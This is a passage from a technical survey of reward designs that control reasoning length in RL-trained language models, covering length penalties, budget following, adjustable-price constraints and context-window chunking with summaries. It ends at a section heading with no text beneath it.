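In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared length rewards under identical training conditions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 15,000 mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, using GRPO with groups of 16 responses and the usual division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. They counted a run as collapsed when average reasoning length fell below a threshold, such as 500 tokens on MATH, and accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more.

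In the central experiment, correct answers earned a brevity bonus with a weight of 0.3, and a second weight, β, controlled a length term for wrong answers. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems and the average number of tokens. Before training, the model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens.

| β | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
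| 0, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

Every run with β above 0 collapsed. Even the run with β = 0.01, a weight 30 times smaller than that of the bonus, collapsed by step 800. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the length term on wrong answers. In mixed groups, the term applies a small, constant pressure to shorten wrong answers. In groups that are all wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards enlarges that pressure. No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed √15, or 3.87, under GRPO's formula, so the enlarged advantages cannot diverge to infinity as lengths become nearly equal, contrary to the paper's description. The problem is that the pressure stays at full strength even when the difference in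 length is trivial. In a group of two wrong answers, lengths of 3,990 and 4,000 tokens give advantages of 1 and −1, the same as lengths of 1,000 and 7,000.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this mechanism than it appears from the table, because one of the two runs with β = 0 also collapsed. If runs like these collapse half the time anyway, the other three would all collapse by chance one time in eight. The published formula for wrong answers, −β(1 − length/maximum), also penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires. Either the formula contains a sign error or something else caused these collapses. The brevity bonus is a plausible cause, because all five runs used it and the division enlarges it in groups where every answer is correct. A model that starts at 88.8% on MATH probably produces many such groups.

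A separate run with a flat penalty, c − 0.3 × length/maximum, clearly did penalize long wrong answers. It ended at 68.0% on MATH with 561 tokens and solved none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. Even the β = 0 run classed as stable fell from 30.0% to 10.0% on AIME 2025 and from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, so its MATH score reflected little of the decline.

The proposed remedy, ACOER, applies a length term only to correct answers. A correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus that depends on its length relative to a budget. The budget is 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The weight of the bonus starts at 0.02. Each adjustment multiplies it by 1.02, or by 0.95 if accuracy has dropped by 2 points or more over 100 steps.

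| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy with ACOER | Tokens before | Tokens with ACOER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 500 problems | 88.8% | 88.4% | 5,553 | 2,134 |
| MATH, hard problems | 76.4% | 78.1% | 7,958 | 3,509 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 36.7% | 13,298 | 8,922 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3% | 55.3% | 9,579 | 5,177 |

Training with accuracy as the only reward kept the MATH score at 88.8% and cut tokens to 4,091, so part of ACOER's token reduction did not need a length reward. Lee and colleagues report one ACOER run, which is not enough to show that the method prevents a collapse that occurred in one of two similar runs. Also, lowering the bonus weight when accuracy drops reduces the pressure to shorten answers only in groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. When every answer in a group is correct, the division cancels the weight, as it cancels α for Arora and Zanette.

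### The cost on hard problems

Many of these experiments save half the tokens or more with almost no change in average accuracy, which suggests that responses can be shortened without harm. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) make one of the stronger cases for this in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*. They compare each token's log probability with the average for its response, and treat stretches where the model is unusually confident as the core of the reasoning. When a rollout exceeds its budget, they penalize the remaining tokens, but they leave the updates for wrong rollouts unchanged. In one example, the model writes an early "wait" with above-average confidence and catches its misreading of the problem. At 1,273 tokens, it writes "wait" with very low confidence, reopens a settled step and wastes about 700 tokens.

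One version of the method, which adjusts advantages, raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 61.9% to 68.3% while shortening its average answer from 6,252 to 2,313 tokens. But the tests limited each answer to 8,192 tokens. The original model averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME 2025, so the limit must have cut off many of its attempts. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that shorter reasoning helps a model finish within the limit, so some of the gain comes from finishing more answers. The original model would probably score better with a higher limit.

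DeepScaleR-1.5B wrote the shortest answers of the five models before training, so the limit affected it least. Its average accuracy fell from 59.6% to 56.1% with the version that adjusts the KL term and to 55.9% with the one that adjusts advantages. Splitting results by difficulty shows losses in other experiments too. ACOER kept accuracy at 97.7% on the easiest level of MATH while using 79% fewer tokens, but lost 3.8 points on the hardest level. The table expresses three of the larger losses as an exchange rate.

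| Model and test | Accuracy | Tokens | Points lost per 5,000 tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMPO, 35 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 89.6% → 86.5% | 18,900 → 12,454 | 2.4 |
| ACOER, hardest MATH level | 78.4% → 74.6% | 8,404 → 3,986 | 4.3 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, KL version, AIME 2025 | 26.7% → 20.0% | 6,564 → 2,065 | 7.4 |

At λ = 0.00002, a flat penalty allows a loss of up to 10 points for every 5,000 tokens saved, so all three would count as improvements. A developer who mainly needs answers to hard problems should set λ much lower. The AIME figures are uncertain because the test has only 30 problems and DeepScaleR's loss amounts to two of them. The pattern across experiments is stronger evidence than any one of these numbers that saving tokens lowers accuracy on hard problems.

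Zeng and colleagues conclude that problems needing more sequential computation leave less room for shortening. When they pushed too hard for brevity, the model fell into repetition, and its answers sometimes grew longer as accuracy collapsed. The definition used by Lee and colleagues would not cover such a failure, because it requires reasoning to become short. Low confidence is also an imperfect sign of waste. Zeng and colleagues tried deleting low-confidence text from a stronger model's solutions and training other models to imitate the rest, but this failed. They think the deleted text included corrections that later steps depended on.

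## Budgets the model is told and budgets held on average

With a fixed penalty, a developer sets the penalty per token and learns the resulting lengths only after training. Three other kinds of control require more than a fixed penalty. A user may want about 1,000 tokens of reasoning for one request and 4,000 for the next, so the model has to follow a length given in the prompt. A model may have to choose a length for each problem, so that easy ones use few tokens. And a company may be able to pay for an average of 2,000 tokens per answer, however long any single answer is.

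### Obeying a length stated in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added the instruction "Think for n tokens" to each training problem, drew n at random between 100 and 4,000, and trained with GRPO on the reward

reward = c − α × |target − length|

where c is again 1 or 0 for correctness and α is 0.0003. For a target of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of exactly that length scores 1 and a correct answer of 2,600 tokens scores 0.82. A correct answer of 500 tokens scores only 0.55, so this version, L1-Exact, rewards padding.

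A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as an upper limit:

reward = c × clip(α × (target − length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. With the same α, correct answers of 500, 2,000 and 2,600 tokens now score 0.95, 0.50 and 0.32, and wrong answers score 0 at any length. The limit is soft so that a correct answer slightly over it scores higher than a wrong one.

On mathematics tests, the average length of L1-Exact's answers came within about 3% of the target, but answers that were too long and too short cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, which counts both, was 18%, as if the model had alternated between 1,640 and 2,360 tokens for a target of 2,000. Longer training reduced this error to 10%. Control was weaker on subjects outside the training data, with average errors of 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge.

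Training the model to follow a length target worked much better than budget forcing, which cuts the reasoning off at the limit or inserts "Wait" to prolong it. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher. L1-Exact scored only about 1% below the same starting model trained without length targets under the same 4,000-token limit, and L1-Max matched that model. Words that signal self-correction and checking were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token answers as in 512-token ones, so a short target removes some of the checking.

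In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) applied the exact reward to QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. To make the task easier to learn, they drew targets from a short list: 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens in one run, and 2,000 to 10,000 in steps of 2,000 in the other. The model solved more training problems as both runs went on, but the length penalties shrank much more slowly than in trials with smaller models. Both runs ended before the model could follow a target precisely. Keeping α at 0.0003 also changed the balance between accuracy and length, because the penalty is proportional to the error in tokens. Missing the target by 20% lowers the reward by 0.06 at 1,000 tokens and by 0.60 at 10,000.

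### Reminders, self-chosen budgets and many cutoffs

A language model has no token counter, so a number at the start of the prompt becomes hard to follow thousands of tokens later. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, have the software insert a special token after each eighth of the budget, which marks how much remains. Their length reward is lopsided:

length reward = max(1 − γ × ((budget − length) / budget)², 0)

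Here γ is 1 within the budget and 16 beyond it. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a 1,500-token answer receives 94% of the length reward and a 2,500-token answer receives none. Correctness makes up 70% of the total reward, and length and correct formatting make up 15% each.

Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model what the special tokens mean. Reinforcement learning followed, with budgets of 6,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens in turn, and then a mixture. The share of answers that finished within 2,000 tokens rose from 47.0% after the first stage to 86.8% after the fourth. Reminders at fixed fractions of the budget worked better than reminders every 50 or 250 tokens, and better than no reminders.

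On two of the three mathematics tests, accuracy averaged 4.2 points higher than the original model's across budgets. Better pacing helped little on the harder problems of AIME 2024. A 1.5-billion-parameter model with reminders scored 16.3% within 2,000 tokens, against 14.8% for the original, and both scored 28.9% within 10,000.

The user of such a model still has to know a sensible budget. *SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to write its own budget before the solution. Training penalizes a budget that exceeds the length at which the starting model solved the problem. If the starting model failed, the budget has no upper limit. A second term rewards solutions whose length is close to the budget. With a tolerance of 25% and a budget of 2,000 tokens, a correct solution scores highest at 1,500 tokens and a wrong one at 2,500. Solutions outside that range get the lowest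 score for their category, correct or wrong. The settings ensure that every correct answer in the required format scores at least as high as every wrong one.

When the model had to learn the format, make a sensible forecast and answer correctly all at once, it often learned only to write a number in the right place. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned it on 3,630 examples with budgets filled in. The table shows the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs.

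| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.1% | 84.1% | 2,865 | 1,232 |
| MATH, 500 problems | 74.9% | 78.5% | 5,327 | 2,327 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.2% | 21.1% | 14,444 | 4,288 |

The model used more tokens on harder problems. A user who reads the forecast can decide whether to wait. The user can also set the number, which makes it a target rather than a forecast.

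AnytimeReasoner, another method from 2025, works without telling the model a token budget. It cuts one chain of thought at several lengths, has the model answer from each cut, and rewards correct answers. Suppose the cuts fall at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens and count equally. A rollout that has the right answer from 6,000 tokens onward scores 0.5, and one that has it from 2,000 onward scores 1. Training therefore favors reaching a usable answer early, which suits a user who may stop the model at any moment. The scores at successive cuts also show roughly where in the rollout the answer became right, which a single reward at the end does not.

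### Holding an average with an adjustable price

None of these methods controls the total number of tokens used, because that depends on which problems arrive and how many tokens each one takes. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) aims to maximize the expected reward E[r] while keeping the expected length E[L] at or below a budget B.

The standard approach to such a problem puts a price λ on breaking the constraint and combines both parts in one expression, the Lagrangian:

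E[r] − λ × (E[L] / B − 1)

Training raises this expression by changing the model and lowers it by changing λ, which may not fall below 0. The slope of the expression with respect to λ is −(E[L] / B − 1). A step that lowers the expression moves against that slope, which gives

new λ = λ + η × (average length / B − 1)

where η is a step size. The price rises while the average exceeds the budget and falls otherwise. Each training step first updates the model at the current price, then updates the price from the average length in the batch.

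The table shows three steps for a budget of 2,000 tokens, starting from λ = 0.100. The step size, η = 0.01, is one of those that Liu and colleagues tested. The batch averages are invented.

| Step | Average length | Change in λ | New λ | New reward for a correct 4,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | +0.005 | 0.105 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2,400 | +0.002 | 0.107 | 0.893 |
| 3 | 1,800 | −0.001 | 0.106 | 0.894 |

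The penalty weight λ changes slowly. Starting from 0, it would take 20 updates with answers 50% over budget to reach 0.10. If answers stay within the budget for long enough, λ returns to 0 and training becomes ordinary GRPO, whereas a fixed penalty would still apply.

The last column uses a modified penalty. The plain derivation penalizes an answer by λ × (length − B) / B, which gives answers under the budget B a bonus for becoming even shorter. With that penalty and a budget of 1,500 tokens, answers shrank to almost nothing early in training and the reward dropped sharply. Liu and colleagues therefore penalize only tokens beyond the budget. They also cap λ at B / (maximum length − B), so that a correct answer always scores above a wrong one.

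A true average budget lets short answers make up for long ones, but when only the excess is penalized, any answer over budget loses reward whenever λ is above 0. Liu and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the loss in expected reward is at most the budget B divided by the maximum length. This guarantee is very weak, since a budget of 2,000 tokens and a 4,000-token cap in training would allow a loss of 50 percentage points.

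They also keep GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When all the answers in a group are equally correct, this division cancels λ, just as it cancels the weight of a fixed penalty. Applying no penalty within the budget limits the problem, because the pressure to shorten answers stops once every answer in the group fits.

In their comparison, all the methods start from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepScaleR model. The figures are averages over four mathematics tests.

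| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| L1-Max | 45.4% | 2,231 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| Hou and colleagues' falling cap | 49.7% | 2,819 |
| LACONIC, budget of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |

LACONIC used 52% fewer tokens than the untrained model and scored 0.8 points lower. It still averaged more than 2,000 tokens, because training holds the average only for the mixture of problems used in training. The model used 1,556 tokens on the MATH test and 3,976 on AIME 2024, which counts for a quarter of the average here. Most of the loss in accuracy also came from AIME, where accuracy fell from 38.8% to 34.8%. If a company's customers started asking harder questions, the company would exceed its budget even with the same model.

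### Length-overfitting and Toggle

A budget that works in training can cause problems when the user later allows more tokens. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report by the Kimi team, found that models trained under rigid budgets often kept their reasoning short on complex problems instead of using the additional tokens, which it calls length-overfitting. The effect varies by model, and Hou and colleagues' small model wrote well past its training cap when allowed to, though longer responses do not necessarily solve more problems.

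The Kimi team's remedy, Toggle, switches between two rewards every m updates. In the budget phase,

reward = r if the model's accuracy on the problem is below a threshold, or if length ≤ budget; otherwise 0

where r is the ordinary outcome reward. In the other phase, the reward is r and rollouts may run to the maximum length. The budget for each problem is a chosen percentile of the lengths of its correct rollouts. The software estimates it once, at the start of training.

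Suppose the threshold is 50%, the percentile is the 50th, and the model solves a problem in five of eight rollouts, using 4,000, 5,000, 6,000, 9,000 and 14,000 tokens. The budget is then 6,000 tokens. During a budget phase, a correct rollout of 9,000 tokens scores 0 as long as the model's accuracy on the problem stays at or above 50%. In the next phase, it scores 1. A problem that the model solves in only two of eight rollouts has no limit in either phase. Because the budget is fixed, shorter answers do not lower it, though they can when the standard is computed from each group of rollouts.

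On Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model, Toggle reduced output by 25 to 30% on average with a negligible effect on performance. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much less common. Training on mathematics and programming alone also shortened answers to science and general knowledge questions, with slightly lower scores. These results show that Toggle shortens output, but they are weaker evidence about length-overfitting because they compare the model with its version before Toggle. A direct test would compare it with a model that was trained under a permanent budget and then given more tokens.

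### Several effort levels in one model

Commercial models usually offer named effort levels instead of token targets. *Kimi K3* (July 2026), the report on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, describes reinforcement learning at multiple effort levels in general, agentic and coding tasks. According to the commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the developers trained nine teacher models, one for each of three reasoning intensities in each of the three domains, and then distilled them into one model. Research notes on *Kimi K3* specify on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and training moves its token probabilities toward a teacher's.

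*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) describes the budget reward for the agentic teachers as a step function. In the version it attributes to Kimi K3, any rollout over its budget scores −1, even if it succeeds. Training a separate teacher for each effort level has a plausible advantage over mixing the levels from the start, because a harsh limit at low effort cannot shorten the high-effort teacher's reasoning. However, it requires nine reinforcement learning runs instead of one.

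At launch, Kimi (2026) made "max" the default setting and planned to add "low" and "high" later. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, notes that the model always thinks, even at the lowest setting.

A higher effort level does not always give better results. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared default and high effort in six models. High effort raised the overall scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. Its score dropped most on 28 tasks that required the agent to notice a problem nobody had assigned to it, where it passed 52% of runs at default effort and 27% at high effort. At high effort, it wrote 26% more tokens per run but made 54 tool calls instead of 89, so it read less of the shared workspace where the problem was.

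### Agents with one budget for many turns

An agent that calls tools and reads their results over many turns has to divide one budget among those turns. Lamb and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent completes requests by writing code that operates simulated apps, and on a simple grid world. They limited tokens, tool calls or turns in separate training runs. At every turn, the software showed the agent its total and remaining budget.

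That information helped little without training. With a budget of 36 turns, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model finished only 37% of AppWorld tasks within budget, and the untrained 4-billion-parameter model finished 19%. Training on task success alone helped, but the agents still often went over budget. The researchers then compared ten rewards that take the budget into account, six of which are shown in the table. The last column gives the average gap between each method and the best method at each budget, in percentage points of tasks solved within budget.

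| Reward | Treatment of spending | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | Learned charge for overspending, plus a charge for its size | 2.9 |
| Gate | An overspent rollout scores 0 | 3.3 |
| Linear-Cost | Every unit costs something from the first action | 3.8 |
| Gate-Neg | An overspent rollout scores −1 | 6.0 |
| Trunc | The software stops the rollout at the budget | 7.6 |
| Linear-Mag | A charge that grows from 0 beyond the budget | 14.0 |

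Gate and Trunc both give a task no credit if it is unfinished when the budget runs out. Gate lets the rollout continue, so the update also makes the actions after the limit less likely. Trunc stops the rollout at the limit, which saves computation but loses that information. Linear-Mag generalizes *DAPO*'s graded penalty, and its poor result suggests that a gently increasing penalty is not enough to keep an agent within its limit. The Linear-Cost reward comes from the September 2026 report on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each comparison used a single random seed, so the differences among the top three may be due to chance.

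Gate-Neg generally produced the agents most likely to finish within budget without being stopped, though they solved fewer tasks. Lamb and colleagues suspect that the agents became hesitant near the limit. Gate-Neg may still be a good choice for a user who cannot enforce a limit from outside.

Dual extends the adjustable penalty to many budgets by learning a separate penalty for each one. A single constraint on the average overrun would let an agent exceed tight budgets and compensate on generous ones. Agents trained with Gate or Dual also made more tool calls per turn when they had fewer turns, about 1.9 with 10 turns compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. Agents trained on success alone made about one call per turn at any budget. The improvements carried over to budgets absent from training and, for turn limits, to a different set of personal-assistant tasks.

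### A target too short for any correct solution

If a user asks for 500 tokens and the shortest correct solution takes 1,500, the model cannot both answer correctly and keep to the requested length. The reward determines which it learns to do. The table gives the rewards computed from the formulas, with α = 0.0003 for both versions of L1 and assuming correct formatting. The last column gives the probability of success above which a 1,500-token attempt has a higher expected reward than a wrong answer at 500 tokens.

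| Reward | Wrong, 500 tokens | Correct, 1,500 tokens | Wrong, 1,500 tokens | Overrunning pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-Exact | 0 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 30% |
| L1-Max | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| BudgetThinker | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 21% |
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Gate-Neg | 0 | −1 | −1 | Never |

Under L1-Exact, a capable model learns to ignore the target, while a weaker one learns to meet it and get the problem wrong. If the solution needed 4,000 tokens, even a model certain to solve the problem would score −0.05, less than it would get by meeting the target. Under Gate, every rollout scores 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem, just as it would if no solution fit under a completion cap. Under Gate-Neg, the model learns to stop within the budget with a wrong answer.

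Toggle mostly avoids the conflict by basing each budget on correct solutions the model has already written and by removing the budget where accuracy is low. LACONIC allows the long answer but lowers its score. With a budget of 500 tokens and λ = 0.1, the correct 1,500-token solution scores 0.80, and other answers have to be shorter to keep the average within the budget.

When the limit is a real deadline, the model's most useful response may be to report that 500 tokens are too few. All five rewards in the table score that report as a wrong answer. A guess of the same length is occasionally right, so training favors guessing.

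## Reasoning across several context windows under one final reward

The budgets above mostly limit how much a model writes, but developers can instead limit how much text it sees at once. A model can think for 100,000 tokens while seeing only 8,000 at a time, as long as it carries the right information from one window to the next. The verifier still checks only the final answer, so training has to use that one reward to improve what the model writes in every window, including early ones it can no longer read by the time it answers.

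### One long pass or many short ones

Attention comparisons grow with the square of the length, so a single pass of 100,000 tokens needs about 5 billion. If the software instead drops all but the last 4,000 tokens whenever the window reaches 8,000, the first chunk adds 8,000 tokens of thinking and each later chunk adds 4,000, so 100,000 tokens take 24 chunks. Each chunk needs about 32 million comparisons, for a total of about 768 million.

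| Total thinking | Chunks | Comparisons in one pass | Comparisons in chunks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 tokens | 5 | 288 million | 160 million | 1.8 times |
| 100,000 tokens | 24 | 5 billion | 768 million | 6.5 times |
| 1 million tokens | 249 | 500 billion | 8 billion | 63 times |

Total computation falls by less than this because the model processes most tokens twice, when it writes them and again when it reads them at the start of the next chunk. The 24 chunks contain 192,000 tokens, so the computation outside attention nearly doubles. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, calculated that the saving and the extra computation cancel out at about 30,000 tokens for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At one million tokens, chunking needs one-seventeenth of the computation overall.

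Chunks also save memory. During generation, the model stores intermediate results for every token in its window. For this small model, the results for a million tokens fill an H100, a data-center GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. With chunks, the memory per rollout stops growing after 8,000 tokens, so the GPU can work on more rollouts at once.

### Delethink passes on a tail of text

Aghajohari and colleagues used these chunks in a training method called Delethink. The model reads the problem and writes up to 8,000 tokens. If it has not finished, the software starts a new prompt containing the problem, the first 100 tokens of the first chunk (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens written. The model then writes up to 4,000 more. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches five chunks in total, or 24,000 tokens of thinking, and the verifier then scores the final answer.

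As usual in GRPO, every token the model generates in a rollout gets the same advantage, including tokens in the first chunk that the last chunk no longer contains. The model is trained on the text it generated in each chunk. The tail copied from the previous chunk counts as part of the prompt, so it isn't trained on twice.

Rollouts succeed more often when their last 4,000 tokens contain the results needed later, so training reinforces whatever behavior produced those tokens, even though the reward does not score them directly.

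Aghajohari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Delethink matched or beat ordinary training with a 24,000-token cap on three mathematics competitions, and an ordinary run with an 8,000-token cap trailed Delethink by 5.5%. Each Delethink training step took 215 seconds, compared with 248.5 for the ordinary 24,000-token run. Generation was faster, at 130 seconds instead of 170, but computing the updates was slightly slower, as expected from the double processing at this length.

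The trained models differed more when they could reason for longer than in training. The ordinarily trained model stopped improving near its training limit, while the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens. Much of this benefit may come from generating in chunks rather than from training in chunks. When the researchers ran the ordinarily trained model in 8,000-token chunks, its score rose by nearly 4%, almost as much as it had gained from all its reinforcement learning. They suspect that a model with little text in view behaves as if it had plenty of room left. The effect disappeared with 16,000-token chunks.

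They then raised the limit to 23 chunks, or 96,000 tokens, and trained for another 150 steps on harder problems. The model reached 49% on AIME 2024, using 36,000 tokens on average. They estimate that training at an average length of around 95,000 tokens would take 7 months on one H100 with Delethink and 27 months without it. They could not afford the run without Delethink, so they did not compare the two methods' accuracy at that length.

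Delethink works partly because models can already reason in chunks before they are trained to. Without chunk training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered most of its usual accuracy in 8,000-token chunks, and shrinking the tail from 7,000 tokens to 1,000 made almost no difference. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did better with longer tails. The method is weaker on large crosswords, because deleting text can remove words the model has already found. Models without chunk training solved 7×7 crosswords about as well in chunks as in one pass, but did worse on 14×14 ones. Chunks of 2,000 tokens were too short even with training, although the model still improved on its starting point.

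### InftyThink+ passes on a summary

In *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the model decides when to end each round and writes a summary of its progress, instead of passing on a tail of whatever it wrote last. The next round starts with only the problem and the latest summary. The process ends when the model writes a conclusion in place of a summary, or after five rounds.

Models do not do this unprompted, so the researchers began with supervised fine-tuning. They cut 114,000 worked solutions into segments of at most 6,000 tokens and had another model write summaries of at most 1,000 tokens. The old summary, 6,000 tokens of new reasoning and the new summary therefore fit in a round of 8,000 tokens. A Delethink chunk of the same size adds only 4,000 tokens of reasoning, because the tail takes up the other half.

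Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

reward = c × (1 − ((rounds − 1) / 5)²)

where c is again 1 or 0 for correctness. A correct answer earns 1 in one round, 0.96 in two, 0.84 in three, 0.64 in four and 0.36 in five. The reward counts rounds, not tokens, so a longer round costs nothing as long as it does not lead to an extra one.

All the reasoning, summaries and conclusions in a rollout get the same GRPO advantage. Suppose one rollout is correct after two rounds, another after five, and two are wrong. Their advantages are 1.61, 0.08, −0.84 and −0.84, so training barely reinforces the five-round solution.

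The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over three mathematics tests and a science test. Training for both formats started with supervised fine-tuning. Time is the average per response.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, before reinforcement learning | 41.7% | 12,100 | 111 |
| One pass, after | 47.3% | 14,450 | 149 |
| Summaries, before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14,240 | 78 |
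| Summaries, after, correctness only | 54.0% | 20,020 | 100 |
| Summaries, after, full reward | 50.6% | 10,660 | 48 |

On AIME 2024, training on correctness alone raised the score of the model with summaries from 29.5% to 50.9%, and that of the one-pass model from 26.7% to 38.8%. The advantage was smaller for a stronger 4-billion-parameter model, which averaged 58.7% with summaries and 57.1% without.

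The efficiency term halved the number of tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Its quadratic formula reduces the reward by only 4% when the model uses a second round, whereas a linear one reduces it by 20%. With the linear formula, the number of rounds fell much faster, and accuracy dropped sharply late in training on all three mathematics tests. The model received more reward for brevity while solving fewer problems, even though wrong answers still received none.

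Yan and colleagues also compared their accuracy curves with the published ones for Delethink, which used the same starting model and training problems. InftyThink+ was more accurate throughout on AIME 2024 and 2025. This does not show that summaries are better than tails, since InftyThink+ had the additional supervised fine-tuning. Its correctness-only model also averaged 26,340 tokens on AIME 2025, more than the 24,000 that Delethink allowed in training.

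### When a good summary precedes a mistake

When all rounds in a rollout share one advantage, a good summary can get a negative advantage because of a mistake in a later round. Suppose half of a model's summaries keep an important constraint and lead to a correct answer 70% of the time, while the other half omit it and succeed 40% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.55. Subtracting this average gives a good summary an advantage of 0.45 when the answer is correct and −0.55 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.15. A bad summary averages −0.15. Individual updates often penalize good summaries or reinforce bad ones, but over many rollouts they favor the good ones.

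The signal weakens if the later rounds are unreliable. If good summaries lead to success 45% of the time instead of 70%, their average advantage falls to 0.025. Training then needs roughly 40 times as many rollouts to distinguish good summaries from bad ones with the same confidence.

An experiment by Yan and colleagues suggests that the final reward also influences the summaries. They replaced the model's own summaries with ones written by a separate 4-billion-parameter model. Before reinforcement learning, this raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 29.5% to 32.4%. Afterwards, it lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.4%. The trained model may have learned to write better summaries, or it may have learned to reason better from summaries in its own style, and this experiment can't show which. Under either explanation, the final reward changed how well the model's summaries support its later reasoning.

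The model also learned when to summarize. Forcing a summary after every 5,000 tokens lowered its AIME 2024 score by 1 point before reinforcement learning and by 2.5 points after it. These differences are small for a test of 30 problems, even with 32 attempts at each, but forced timing also lowered the AIME 2025 score more after training than before.

### Compaction in coding models

Coding agents face the same problem in everyday use, because file contents and test results soon fill the window. Their software then compacts the context, replacing it with something shorter. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) distinguishes three methods: masking, which drops text by a fixed rule, such as clearing old tool results; summarization; and learned compaction. Summarization is the default in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Sandlund names OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max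 and Composer, from the coding company Cursor, as models whose training included compaction.

The summary swap gives one reason to do so. A model that has learned only the format of a summary may keep the wrong details, and training on the final reward can correct this. However, the evidence comes from mathematics, where the model sees the full problem statement again in every round. A coding agent's summary may also have to record which files the agent changed and which repairs failed.

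### Agents that delegate to copies of themselves

Tails and summaries carry the work from one context window to the next in sequence. A recursive agent can instead split a task, give the parts to fresh copies of itself, and combine their results. Each copy starts with an empty window and can create further copies, so a rollout is a tree of attempts with the original task at the top.

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained one model to fill every position in such a tree. The agent writes and runs Python code, which can call a function that launches a sub-agent with a stated goal and returns its result. The update trains the text of every agent in the tree. Each agent receives

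reward = own success + λ × share of its direct sub-agents that succeeded

The second term is a delegation bonus. The researchers set λ to 0.4 on one task, where the untrained model delegated too little, and to 0 on the other two. An agent's advantage is its reward minus the average top-level reward of other rollouts of the original task. GRPO's usual comparison would not work for sub-agents because each rollout divides the task differently, so few sub-agents attempt the same subtask.

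Sub-agents can also outnumber top-level agents and dominate the update, so the method gives each level of the tree the same total weight. If a batch contains 100 top-level attempts and 900 sub-agents one level below, each top-level attempt counts nine times as much as each sub-agent.

The main test was a crafting game in which an agent has to make a target item by first making a series of intermediate items. Training used only medium-difficulty tasks. The table shows the share of tasks a 4-billion-parameter agent solved when it worked alone and when it could delegate.

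| Context window | Tasks | Alone | With delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | All | 24% | 95% |
| 8,000 tokens | Hard | 0% | 88% |
| 40,000 in training, 256,000 in testing | All | 73% | 96% |
| 40,000 in training, 256,000 in testing | Hard | 20% | 88% |

The larger windows could hold every task, so the lower half of the table shows that delegation does more than save space. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to the extra rewards and easier practice problems that subtasks provide.

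Delegation saves time only when the parts can run in parallel. In the crafting game, 84% of sub-agents ran alongside others, and the recursive agent solved hard tasks 2.5 times faster than the single agent. On research questions that required a chain of web searches, fewer than 2% of sub-agents ran alongside others. The recursive agent answered 40% of 50 test questions, compared with 24% for the single agent, but took 18 times as long on the questions both solved.

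### Credit within a team

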